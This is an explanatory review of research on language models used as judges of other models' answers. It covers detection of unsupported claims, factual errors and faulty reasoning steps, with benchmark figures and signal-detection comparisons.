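Adding the reference summary removed most of the benefit of giving the judge the article. Two good summaries of the same article can include different facts, and the judge seems to have treated facts missing from the reference as errors. It could have checked those facts against the article, but comparing two short summaries is probably easier.

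On HaluEval's questions, which have one correct answer each, the reference raised balanced accuracy to 0.92, compared with 0.85 for a judge that saw the source. This fits the contrast between factual errors and instruction violations in the FBI experiments.

### Entailment models

A much smaller model, called an entailment model, can also compare an answer with its source by estimating whether one piece of text follows from another. Kumar and colleagues used one to link each claim in an answer to the sentences that supported or contradicted it. On 390 RAGTruth answers, this system found 92.7% of the errors and raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer. Gemini, given the same sources, found 91.5% and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer. Gemini's figures include every complaint it made in any of three runs, which increased both its recall and its false alarms.

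The links between claims and evidence were essential. Without them, the same entailment model had a recall of only 64% when it compared pairs of texts.

The system failed on paraphrased text. It flagged 96% of the flawed summaries from HaluEval, but also 92% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 0.62, far below the 0.80 Gemini achieved with the document. In *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026), an entailment model also did worse on contradictions than on additions, with an area under the curve of 0.67 for evident contradictions and 0.81 for subtle additions.

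*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) reports a larger gap between entailment models and judges. On HaluEval's questions, a combination of two entailment models wrongly flagged 57% of the correct answers, while GPT-4o-mini flagged 7%. But the entailment models' threshold was set to catch about 95% of the wrong answers, and GPT-4o-mini caught 67%. Measured by d′, which takes both rates into account, the entailment models score about 1.3 and GPT-4o-mini about 1.9, so the judge was still better, but by less than the false-alarm rates suggest.

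### Revising on a blind judge's advice

Some systems send the judge's complaints back to the model that wrote the answer, which then revises it, so false alarms can make answers worse. Kumar and colleagues tested this on instructions with constraints from IFEval, questions from HaluEval, and grade-school math problems. For IFEval and the math problems, the "blind" judge did not see the task itself. For HaluEval, it saw the question but not the source.

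| | IFEval constraints met | HaluEval answers correct | Math solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| With a blind judge's complaints | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| With no complaints, just a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| With complaints from a judge that saw the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| With a program's list of actual failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the blind judge's complaints led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331. When only asked to revise, the models fixed 98 and broke 56. On a subset of 300 answers, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73% after one round of complaints and to 68% after three.

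Because a judge that has never seen the instruction is an extreme case, Kumar and colleagues also ran a more realistic version. The judge saw the user's basic request but not the constraints, as if a developer had put them in a system prompt. The judge's advice still lowered the share of constraints met by 8 percentage points, while simply asking for a revision raised it by 6.

The HaluEval result is weaker evidence that the judge's advice does harm, because the blind judge's advice did about as badly as a bare request to revise. Even with the source, Gemini's advice improved the HaluEval answers by only about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5's improved them by about 16 points.

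### Errors that judges miss with the source in view

A judge that reads a whole summary at once may accept one with a single wrong detail because nearly everything else matches the source. In AggreFact-CNN, these details included a wrong time and two sides that had swapped places. Hobbs and Hinson's system also checks each part separately, and it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its decision models alone caught 21. For eight of the 15 summaries that only the combined system judged correctly, the correct judgment depended on reading sentence by sentence. Checking constraints one at a time has a similar benefit.

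Stricter checking rejects more supported claims when an answer paraphrases its source. On AggreFact-XSum, where the summaries are heavily reworded, the system accepted 65% of the supported claims, while the decision model accepted 77%. On WiCE the figures were 71% and 88%. AI agents that reviewed a sample of the WiCE errors found that the system had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or objected to trivial missing details. To avoid these false alarms, a judge has to accept different wording, but it may then miss changes in meaning.

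The effect of long documents is less clear. Hobbs and Hinson's decision models had a balanced accuracy of about 80% with documents under 200 words and 74–75% with documents of 800 words or more, though the two groups contain different mixtures of datasets. On TRIVIA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 fell from 0.71 with short sources to 0.62 with long ones, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sharp decline. But errors were also rarer in the answers with long sources (28% compared with 40%). If the judge's recall and false-alarm rate were the same for short and long sources, that difference alone would lower F1 from about 0.73 to 0.64. The judge may therefore have been about as good with long sources as with short ones. The F1 of a small model that the researchers had trained on the task fell from 0.73 to 0.50, which is more than the rarity of errors would explain.

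In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, on HaluEval's summaries of long documents, giving the judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.69 to 0.70. Having the judge restate the document first lowered the score to 0.67, even though most of the restatements were accurate. Showing it only the most relevant passages did not help either. Unlike in the RAGTruth test with 11% of the source, the difficulty was probably not just in finding the right passage.

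A judge may accept an addition because it is true, even though the source doesn't support it. In an example from the TRIVIA+ guidelines, an answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar. The article mentions Docter but not his job title, so annotators had to label the sentence "not mentioned". FaithBench's annotators could have labeled the same addition benign. A judge can apply the right rule only if its prompt states whether outside knowledge is allowed. The detection rates for TRIVIA+ do not separate true additions from false ones, so they cannot show how often judges accept an unsupported statement because it is true.

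## Factual errors: what a judge can check from memory

General knowledge can mislead a judge that has a source to check against. Without a source, the judge may have only that knowledge to rely on, unless it can look up the facts.

A judge that relies on memory can make different kinds of mistakes, depending on what it would have answered itself. In this table, the writer is the model whose answer the judge is checking.

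| The judge's own answer | If the writer is right | If the writer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Passes the answer | Flags the error |
| Wrong, same as the writer's | Cannot happen | Misses the error |
| Wrong, different from the writer's | Raises a false alarm | Flags the error for the wrong reason |
| None | Goes by how plausible the answer looks | Goes by how plausible the answer looks |

Real judges don't always follow this pattern. A judge may recognize a correct answer that it could not have produced, or accept a wrong answer to a question it would have answered correctly. But the table shows why a judge's success at detecting factual errors depends so much on which questions it can answer.

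### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues measured this dependence in *No Free Labels* (2025). Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions with worked reference answers, spending about an hour on each, to create the Business and Finance Fundamentals Benchmark (BFF-Bench). The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench.

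Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three people graded each answer against the reference and failed it if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then judged the remaining answers, sometimes with a reference and sometimes without.

The study measures agreement between judges and people with Cohen's kappa:

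κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table separates the questions each judge had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, expert reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, expert reference |
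|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges' verdicts on questions they could not answer were little better than chance. Giving them an expert reference fixed most of this problem. Over all questions, the small Qwen 2.5 7B with a reference agreed with people more closely (0.63) than GPT-4o did without one (0.47). With a reference, GPT-4o scored 0.68.

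Kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, which differs between the two groups of questions. That may be why GPT-4o with a reference appears to do better on questions it could not answer. A second test avoids this problem by having the judge choose between one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o's kappa without a reference was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on the others, so the gap is not only a result of the mix.

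Having the judge write its own reference answer first was no substitute for giving it a correct one. In the test with pairs, writing its own reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the rest. A judge that has written a wrong answer tends to favor answers that match it.

The human graders saw the same expert references as the judges and were told to treat them as correct, which could inflate the agreement. But references written by GPT-4o and verified by people worked nearly as well. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' kappa was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with the verified ones and 0.46 with none. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from having a correct answer, so developers could save effort by having people check model-written references.

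These results depend on applying factual knowledge as well as having it. One BFF-Bench question asks how a $21,000 two-year lease on telephones affects a company's accounts after nine months. The judge must know that accounting rules allow a simplified treatment for low-value items, and work out that nine months' expense is $7,875. A judge that fails this question may not know the rule or may have made an arithmetic mistake. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would fail fewer of the questions.

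### When writer and judge fail on the same questions

A judge that can answer most questions correctly may still be unable to check most of a writer's errors. Suppose a writer and a judge answer the same 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, the judge also gets 20% of the writer's 20 missed questions wrong, or 4. If 70% of their errors overlap, it gets 14 of them wrong.

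Assume that the judge catches 90% of errors on questions it can answer and 15% on the others.

| | Writer's errors the judge can check | Writer's errors it cannot check | Expected catches | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 16 | 4 | 14.4 + 0.6 | 75% |
| 70% overlap | 6 | 14 | 5.4 + 2.1 | 38% |

The judge answers 80% of the questions correctly in both cases, but the overlap halves its recall. The overlap will probably also reduce false alarms, because the gaps in the judge's knowledge affect only 6 of the writer's 80 correct answers instead of 16. A developer who looked only at false alarms might therefore prefer the judge with more overlap.

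The overlap is greatest when a model checks its own answers. A common way to catch errors is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of error. This fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such mistakes self-consistent errors. They took each model's most likely answer to a question and generated 15 more with some randomness. They counted an error as self-consistent if the first answer was wrong and all 15 others meant the same thing.

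The questions came from SciQ, which covers science, and TriviaQA, which covers trivia. Within a model family, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues tested four ways of detecting errors:

- **Probability** treats an answer as suspect if the model assigned a low average probability to its words.
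- **Self-judgment** asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "true".
- **Semantic entropy** generates ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary.
- **A probe** is a small classifier trained to recognize errors from the model's internal activity as it produces the answer.

The table gives the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance, averaged over four models and both sets of questions.

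| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Self-judgment | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy detects errors by looking for variation between repeated answers, so it fails almost by definition on self-consistent errors, where repeated answers don't vary. The drop for self-judgment is more informative, because the model judges its answer without comparing repeated answers. It suggests that models have more trouble recognizing their own errors when they make them consistently.

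A second model can help because it may not make the same mistake. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 70% in the example above, because Llama may also have failed many of the other questions, but with a different wrong answer or with varying ones.

Tan and colleagues had the second model read the writer's answer, trained another probe on the second model's internal activity, and combined the two probes' scores. For Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, adding Llama 3.2 3B raised the area for self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.85, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.88. Even a smaller model helped, but a larger one from another family helped most. This method requires access to the models' internals, so the exact gains may not carry over to a prompted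 judge. Judges can also share errors, which limits how much adding more judges can help.

### Altered facts in scientific answers

In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) tested judges on facts that many readers would not know. They collected highly rated answers from r/AskScience, a moderated forum on Reddit, and had Gemma 2 27B plant an error in each. The model either reversed a statement or replaced a scientific term, for example by changing "your DNA" to "your RNA" in an explanation of how cells copy themselves. The procedure also replaced any other mentions of the term so that the answer would not contradict itself. People rejected more than 40% of the alterations in a trial batch because they were implausible, not clearly false or otherwise unsuitable. The final set pairs 1,001 altered answers with their originals.

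The judges had to decide whether an answer contained an error, find the error, and replace a wrong term with the right one. They received no source. The researchers marked the wrong term for the last task, so a judge that had failed to find it could still correct it. The table gives the accuracy of three judges in percent.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a single answer | 67 | 71 | 67 |
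| Pick the altered answer from a pair | 60 | 56 | 50 |
| Locate a reversed statement | 66 | 61 | 69 |
| Locate a replaced term | 47 | 46 | 13 |
| Correct a replaced term | 28 | 24 | 16 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two tasks. Llama caught 90% of the altered answers but, judging from its precision, also flagged about 55% of the originals. GPT-4o caught 66% and flagged about 33% of the originals. Some of the flagged originals may really contain errors, since the researchers relied largely on the forum's votes to establish that they were correct.

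The drop from judging to correcting may occur partly because a judge can know that a statement is wrong without knowing what is right. The scoring also contributes, since a correction had to match the original term exactly and a valid synonym failed. To locate an error, the judge had to pick words that overlapped substantially with the marked ones. But in 61% of the wrong locations for replaced terms, the judge had picked words unrelated to the error, often a prominent scientific term elsewhere in the answer, so these would still have been wrong under a looser overlap rule.

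Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing two answers is harder than judging one. This seems to contradict tests with planted errors in image descriptions, where comparison helped. But GPT-4o may have had a strong preference for one position in the pair rather than particular trouble comparing the facts. If its published precision and recall are averages over the two positions, they are consistent with a judge that picked the same position almost nine times out of ten. Judging each pair in both orders would distinguish between these explanations.

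### How a long explanation sways the verdict

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A judge could use it to find where the model went wrong, or could mistake fluent reasoning for knowledge. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges assess the same answers with and without the reasoning. One question was who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is. Qwen3-8B misidentified the album in its reasoning and answered Amanda Kessel instead of Lisa Stelly, the reference answer. Weak judges rejected this answer on its own but accepted it when they also saw the reasoning.

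The next table covers 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. It shows the share of wrong answers and the share of correct answers that each judge flagged, calculated from published rates that were given as shares of all answers.

| Writer | Judge | Wrong answers flagged, without → with reasoning | Correct answers flagged, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% |
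| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 83% → 13% | 6% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% → 37% | 8% → 22% |

For Qwen3-8B's answers, the reasoning seems mainly to have lowered the thresholds at which Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek flagged an answer. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, but 77% of the answers were wrong, so almost any judge would gain accuracy by becoming stricter. By the signal detection formulas given earlier, Claude's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones fell slightly, from a d′ of 1.9 to 1.6, and neither GPT-4o's nor DeepSeek's improved. Tu and colleagues instead interpret the results as a sign that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence.

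The judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them. GPT-4o's d′ fell from 2.5 to 0.7 and Claude's from 2.6 to 0.4. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible even when its answer is wrong. A capable model's answers may therefore be especially hard to check if the judge reads its reasoning.

In another experiment, the researchers added four true but irrelevant statements to the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o accepted only 18% of them, down from 49%. Making one of the four statements false lowered this only slightly, to 13%. When the four true statements came at the end of the reasoning instead, GPT-4o accepted 39%. The judges evidently responded to how coherent the reasoning looked, especially at the start.

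These judges had to give a verdict immediately, without reasoning first. The prompt also told them to reply "certain" only if they were sure the answer was correct, so they may have flagged some answers because they were unsure, not because they believed the answer was wrong. Judges that can work out their own answer first might be harder to sway.

A simple precaution is to hide the writer's reasoning from the judge when only the final answer matters. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about teaching children to read, does this so that a long chain of reasoning doesn't overshadow the answer.

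### Looking the facts up

A judge that can't rely on memory can search for evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) compares judges working from memory with the same judges given retrieved evidence. These are average accuracies, in percent, for four small judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

| Questions | Qwen-8B's answers, memory → retrieval | Llama-70B's answers, memory → retrieval |
|---|---|---|
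| TriviaQA | 74 → 83 | 76 → 81 |
| Natural Questions | 58 → 76 | 63 → 71 |
| PopQA | 56 → 87 | 63 → 77 |
| HotpotQA | 62 → 75 | 65 → 69 |

Retrieval helped every judge on every set of questions. The largest gain, from 44% to 88% for one judge, was on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. Gains were smaller on the larger writer's answers. This may be because its remaining errors concern facts that are harder to find or easier to misread, although the table alone is not enough to establish this.

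A judge that uses retrieval checks facts against a source, so it can make the mistakes described in the previous section, such as overlooking a small contradiction. It can also retrieve the wrong passage or one that contains errors.

Long answers contain many facts, which need to be separated before they can be checked. FActScore (2023) splits an answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information, then checks them against a source. But its extraction method was designed for biographies and does not suit other subjects, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) explains. SAFE (2024) extended the approach to the open web. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), it splits the answer into claims, rewrites each to make sense alone, and searches Google up to five times for evidence on each claim it keeps. It also discards claims it classifies as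 irrelevant, and critics found that this removed many claims it could have checked.

Later systems tried to correct these weaknesses and make checking faster. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, so it does not count an opinion as an unsupported fact. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two faster successors. Once it has the evidence, VeriFastScore uses a trained model to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact first has a model assess each claim and searches less when the model is confident. This saves time, but FaStFact might never search for evidence on a claim that the model is confidently wrong about. Self-consistent errors expose the same weakness.

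Splitting an answer into claims appears to be fairly reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One misstated the answer, 13 made no sense without their context, and the model missed three others. The sample covers biographies and a few scientific and geographical subjects, so the method may be less reliable on more complex writing.

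Combining the verdicts is harder. *DeepFact* (2026), which tests several of these systems on research reports, counts a sentence as unsupported if the checker finds any of its claims contradicted or inconclusive. False alarms then accumulate, as they do with long lists of constraints. A true sentence with five claims fails if the search finds no evidence for one of them. This rule treats a failed search as an error in the answer. That is most likely to be unfair on obscure subjects, where the judge also most needs to search.

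### When the reference answer is wrong or incomplete

If someone already knows the correct answer, giving it to the judge is simpler than having the judge search for it. References also helped judges detect altered facts in the FBI experiments. But a wrong reference can be worse than none. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges references with a deliberate mistake, kappa was 0.21, compared with 0.46 without any reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. The judges disregarded the unrelated reference, whereas the slightly wrong one led them to reject correct answers. GPT-4o did sometimes overrule a wrong reference, such as one that confused two kinds of retirement product.

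GPT-4 wrote the original reference answers for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of those answers contained a wrong result or faulty reasoning. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3. A judge that relied on this reference would have marked every correct answer to that question wrong.

References can also be correct but incomplete. If a question has several valid answers and the reference lists only one, a judge that only compares answers with the reference may reject the others. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examined answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA questions from an existing dataset. People who looked up the facts found that about 30% of the answers the dataset marked as wrong were factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marked as correct were wrong. A match with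 the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

Feng and colleagues built a judge called FactForm around this asymmetry. It accepts an answer that matches the reference, unless it finds a separate false statement about what was asked. Otherwise it consults notes that a model has compiled from Wikipedia. The search uses only the question, so a wrong answer cannot lead the judge to passages that seem to support that answer.

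The researchers compared FactForm with a judge that saw only the references and gave a verdict of right or wrong. Both used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and gave scores from 0 to 1, averaged over two runs.

| | Reference only | FactForm |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for wrong answers (ideally 0) | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Average shortfall from 1 for correct answers (ideally 0) | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Area under the curve | 0.89 | 0.99 |

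FactForm was much less likely to reject a correct answer, but slightly more likely to accept a wrong one. Its higher area under the curve suggests that it did more than change its threshold. However, Natural Questions and TriviaQA are well suited to searching Wikipedia, and the method may help less where good evidence is harder to find.

Even a correct reference answer can make a judge too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted only 3% of those they considered wrong. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the official one but less specific. Whether rejecting them is a mistake depends on how much detail the question requires, which the developer can state in the judge's prompt.

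One way to find gaps in a reference is to look for "wrong" answers that many models share. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* reports finding a valid synonym missing from its list of accepted answers because many models had given it. Models can also share a misconception, so a person still has to check the answer before adding it to the list.

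## Reasoning errors: checking steps that are written out

A judge can often check a step of reasoning by redoing it, but it can check a fact from memory only if it knows the fact. In the earlier museum example, the answer gave both numbers needed to check how many paintings were in storage. Being able to redo steps may be why GPT-4-Turbo missed far fewer reasoning errors than other kinds when it scored single answers in the FBI experiments. However, a judge may be unable to redo a step in an Olympiad proof, and it can't check a step this way if the answer leaves it out.

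### Finding the first wrong step

In most tests, the judge has to find the first wrong step, because the steps after it are hard to label as right or wrong. If a solution wrongly concludes that x = 2 and then correctly doubles it to get 4, it is debatable whether the doubling is also an error.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, an early test of this kind. It contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle. In one solution, the model sorts four words alphabetically and leaves "hypochlorite" out of a step, but its final list includes the word and is correct. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the models tested, judged only 53% of the solutions correctly. On all five kinds of puzzle, a model's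 answers improved when it was told where the mistake was, so finding the mistake seemed to be the main obstacle.

Models that reason at length before answering do much better. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 scored 64–92%, depending on the puzzle, where GPT-4 had scored 17–62%. In the same study, the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length scored 51% on word sorting, compared with 3% for the version that doesn't, but both scored 76% on arithmetic.

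*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests error detection on harder mathematics. Experts marked the first wrong step, if any, in 3,400 solutions by 12 models. In one example, the task is to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and gets 28° instead of 152°.

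Each score below is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the judge identified the exact faulty step and the share of correct solutions it accepted. OpenAI's o1-mini reasons at length, unlike GPT-4o.

| Problems | GPT-4o | o1-mini | Solutions with a right answer but a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 79 | 93 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 64 | 89 | 18.8% |
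| OlympiadBench | 51 | 87 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 54 | 82 | 51.8% |

Both judges did worse on harder problems. Checking the final answer is not enough, because on the hardest set, more than half of the solutions with a right answer contained a wrong step (last column).

A judge can identify the faulty step without understanding the mistake. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a judge that found the faulty step in a solution to a handshake problem, then changed the answer to 22 when it should have been 12. The researchers therefore gave credit only if the judge's correction also led to a valid solution.

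A judge that checks steps in order may accept a plausible but faulty step and reject a later one where the error becomes visible, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. Their method also checks whether each step provides a valid basis for the next.

### Steps that do not follow

*C2-Faith* tests separately for steps that do not follow from earlier ones and for steps that are missing. It uses 450 solutions to competition problems in which people had approved every step. For the first test, a language model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed. For example, it might change "add 19x" to "subtract 19x", or "5! = 120" to "4! = 24". Since "4! = 24" is also true, a judge has to check whether the step fits the argument as well as whether it is true.

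In one version of the test, the judge saw the altered step and the steps before it, and decided whether the altered step followed from the earlier ones. In the other, it read the whole solution and named the first step that didn't follow. The judge also did both tasks on the unaltered solutions.

| Judge | Altered steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Exact step found in whole solution | Sound solutions flagged |
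|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 58% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 56% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 68% | 40% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps, but o4-mini was better at telling altered steps from unaltered ones. On single steps, o4-mini's d′, which measures this ability, was 2.7, compared with about 2.1 for both DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4.1.

The judges had more difficulty with whole solutions. They reported an error somewhere in 88–94% of the altered solutions, but they also flagged so many sound ones that d′ fell to between 1.1 and 1.8. Each additional step gives a judge another chance to raise a false alarm, as does each additional constraint in a long list.

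False alarms may also explain why the judges tended to name a step too early, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps on average, since a judge that wrongly suspects an earlier step will name that one. The test could not show much of the delay that Wang and colleagues describe, because the steps after the altered one stayed the same, so the error did not spread.

Results from o4-mini support the idea that judges catch errors by redoing steps. It caught 93–95% of the alterations that only swapped numbers or operators, compared with 81% of the 37 that reworded a step more heavily. The altered steps it missed also contained fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught, so there was less to recalculate.

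### Steps that are missing

For the second test, the researchers deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from the same solutions and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of these steps gone, the average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference rating of 2.2.

GPT-4.1 also produced the reference ratings, but for those it was given the original solution and the deleted steps. It rated the same solutions 2.95 without this information and 2.2 with it, which suggests that it often failed to detect the gaps. But no person rated the solutions, and a missing step isn't always a flaw, because a reader can often fill in a line of algebra. Ratings from all three judges did fall as more steps were deleted, so the judges were at least somewhat sensitive to the gaps.

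### Do different judges miss the same errors?

According to *C2-Faith*, the three judges' misses on altered steps overlapped little, and combining the judges could raise detection above 98%. All three caught 79.8% of the altered steps. Of the rest, GPT-4.1 alone missed 40 and o4-mini alone missed 4.

These counts suggest that the judges' misses overlap considerably. o4-mini missed 36 steps, 32 of which at least one other judge also missed. The published figures imply that GPT-4.1 missed at least 23 of the 36. If the two judges' misses were unrelated, it would have missed only about 6. Some altered steps may be hard for any judge, and a few may still be correct. Flagging a step whenever any of the three judges objects would also combine their false alarms, so the rate would be at least 30%, which is DeepSeek-V3.1's rate alone.

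Voting was even less useful in *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a test of 16 small judges on answers to math, science and general reasoning questions. The best individual judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time, and the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time. Laddha and colleagues attribute the small gain to the top judges making mostly the same mistakes.

### Accepting wrong answers

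About 60–65% of the mistakes made by the three best judges in *SLMJury* were wrong answers they accepted, and the rest were right answers they rejected. If most of the answers were right, the judges' error rates on wrong and right answers were much more unequal than these shares. Suppose 20% of the answers were wrong, a judge was right 90% of the time, and 62% of its mistakes were wrong answers it accepted. It would accept 31% of the wrong answers but reject fewer than 5% of the right ones.

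The judges had the correct answer, were told to look only at the final answer, and gave one-word verdicts. The result is therefore evidence that they tend to accept answers, but it doesn't measure how well they check steps.

Letting a judge reason did not always help. Reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on one set of math problems from 96% to 86%. Most of its mistakes were on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. Laddha and colleagues suggest that it followed the writer's plausible steps instead of checking the result. But reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on questions about what a pronoun refers to.

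### Altered facts can look unlikely

Planted errors may distort the comparison between reasoning and factual errors. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes a question and a possible answer. The researchers trained it only on reasoning questions, then had it pick the correct answer from several candidates. They compared it with a simple method that picks the answer whose words the model assigns the highest probability. The table gives accuracy in percent for detectors based on Llama 3.1 8B.

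| Test | Trained detector | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (average of eight sets) | 73 | 55 |
| Altered facts, Wikipedia | 52 | 58 |
| Altered facts, news | 58 | 72 |
| Altered facts, expert answers | 70 | 75 |
| Claims checked against evidence | 67 | 65 |

The detector chose correctly far more often than chance on all four factual tests, although it had never been trained on factual errors. This suggests that the model's internal activity contains a signal of correctness common to both types of error. However, the "reasoning" sets are mostly multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations, without written steps. They also test knowledge, so the transfer to facts is less surprising.

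Likelihood was 18 percentage points worse than the detector on reasoning but better on all three sets of altered facts. Each wrong answer in those sets is a fluent passage with one fact changed, which tends to make the passage less likely. A wrong conclusion in an argument does not necessarily make the text less likely.

A model's own factual errors usually won't stand out in this way, because models tend to write what they find likely. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probability was barely better than chance at detecting errors that a model made consistently. If prompted judges also rely partly on how likely a statement looks, tests with planted factual errors overstate how well the judges detect natural ones. The advantage for reasoning errors in the FBI experiments might then be even larger with natural errors, provided the judge can still redo the steps.

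### Problems that are too hard for the judge

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on steps that are much harder to redo. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems. Most of these problems have no single answer to check a solution against. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps and found 42% of them wrong, including steps that depended on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification.

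Pandit and colleagues report two different averages of the judges' accuracy on correct steps and their accuracy on wrong steps, from which the two rates can be calculated. The averages don't show which rate belongs to which kind of step, so the table lists the higher one as accuracy on correct steps. This assumption fits the finding that weaker judges passed nearly every step, and d′ is the same either way.

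| Judge | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% | 2.4 |
| o3 | 62% | 5% | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 52% | 3% | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% | 1.0 |

GPT-4.1 caught 83% of the altered steps in *C2-Faith* but only 14% of the wrong steps here. Part of the difference comes from a higher threshold for flagging a step, since it also flagged fewer correct steps. With the same false-alarm rate as in *C2-Faith*, it would have caught about 43% of the wrong steps, still only about half the share it caught in *C2-Faith*.

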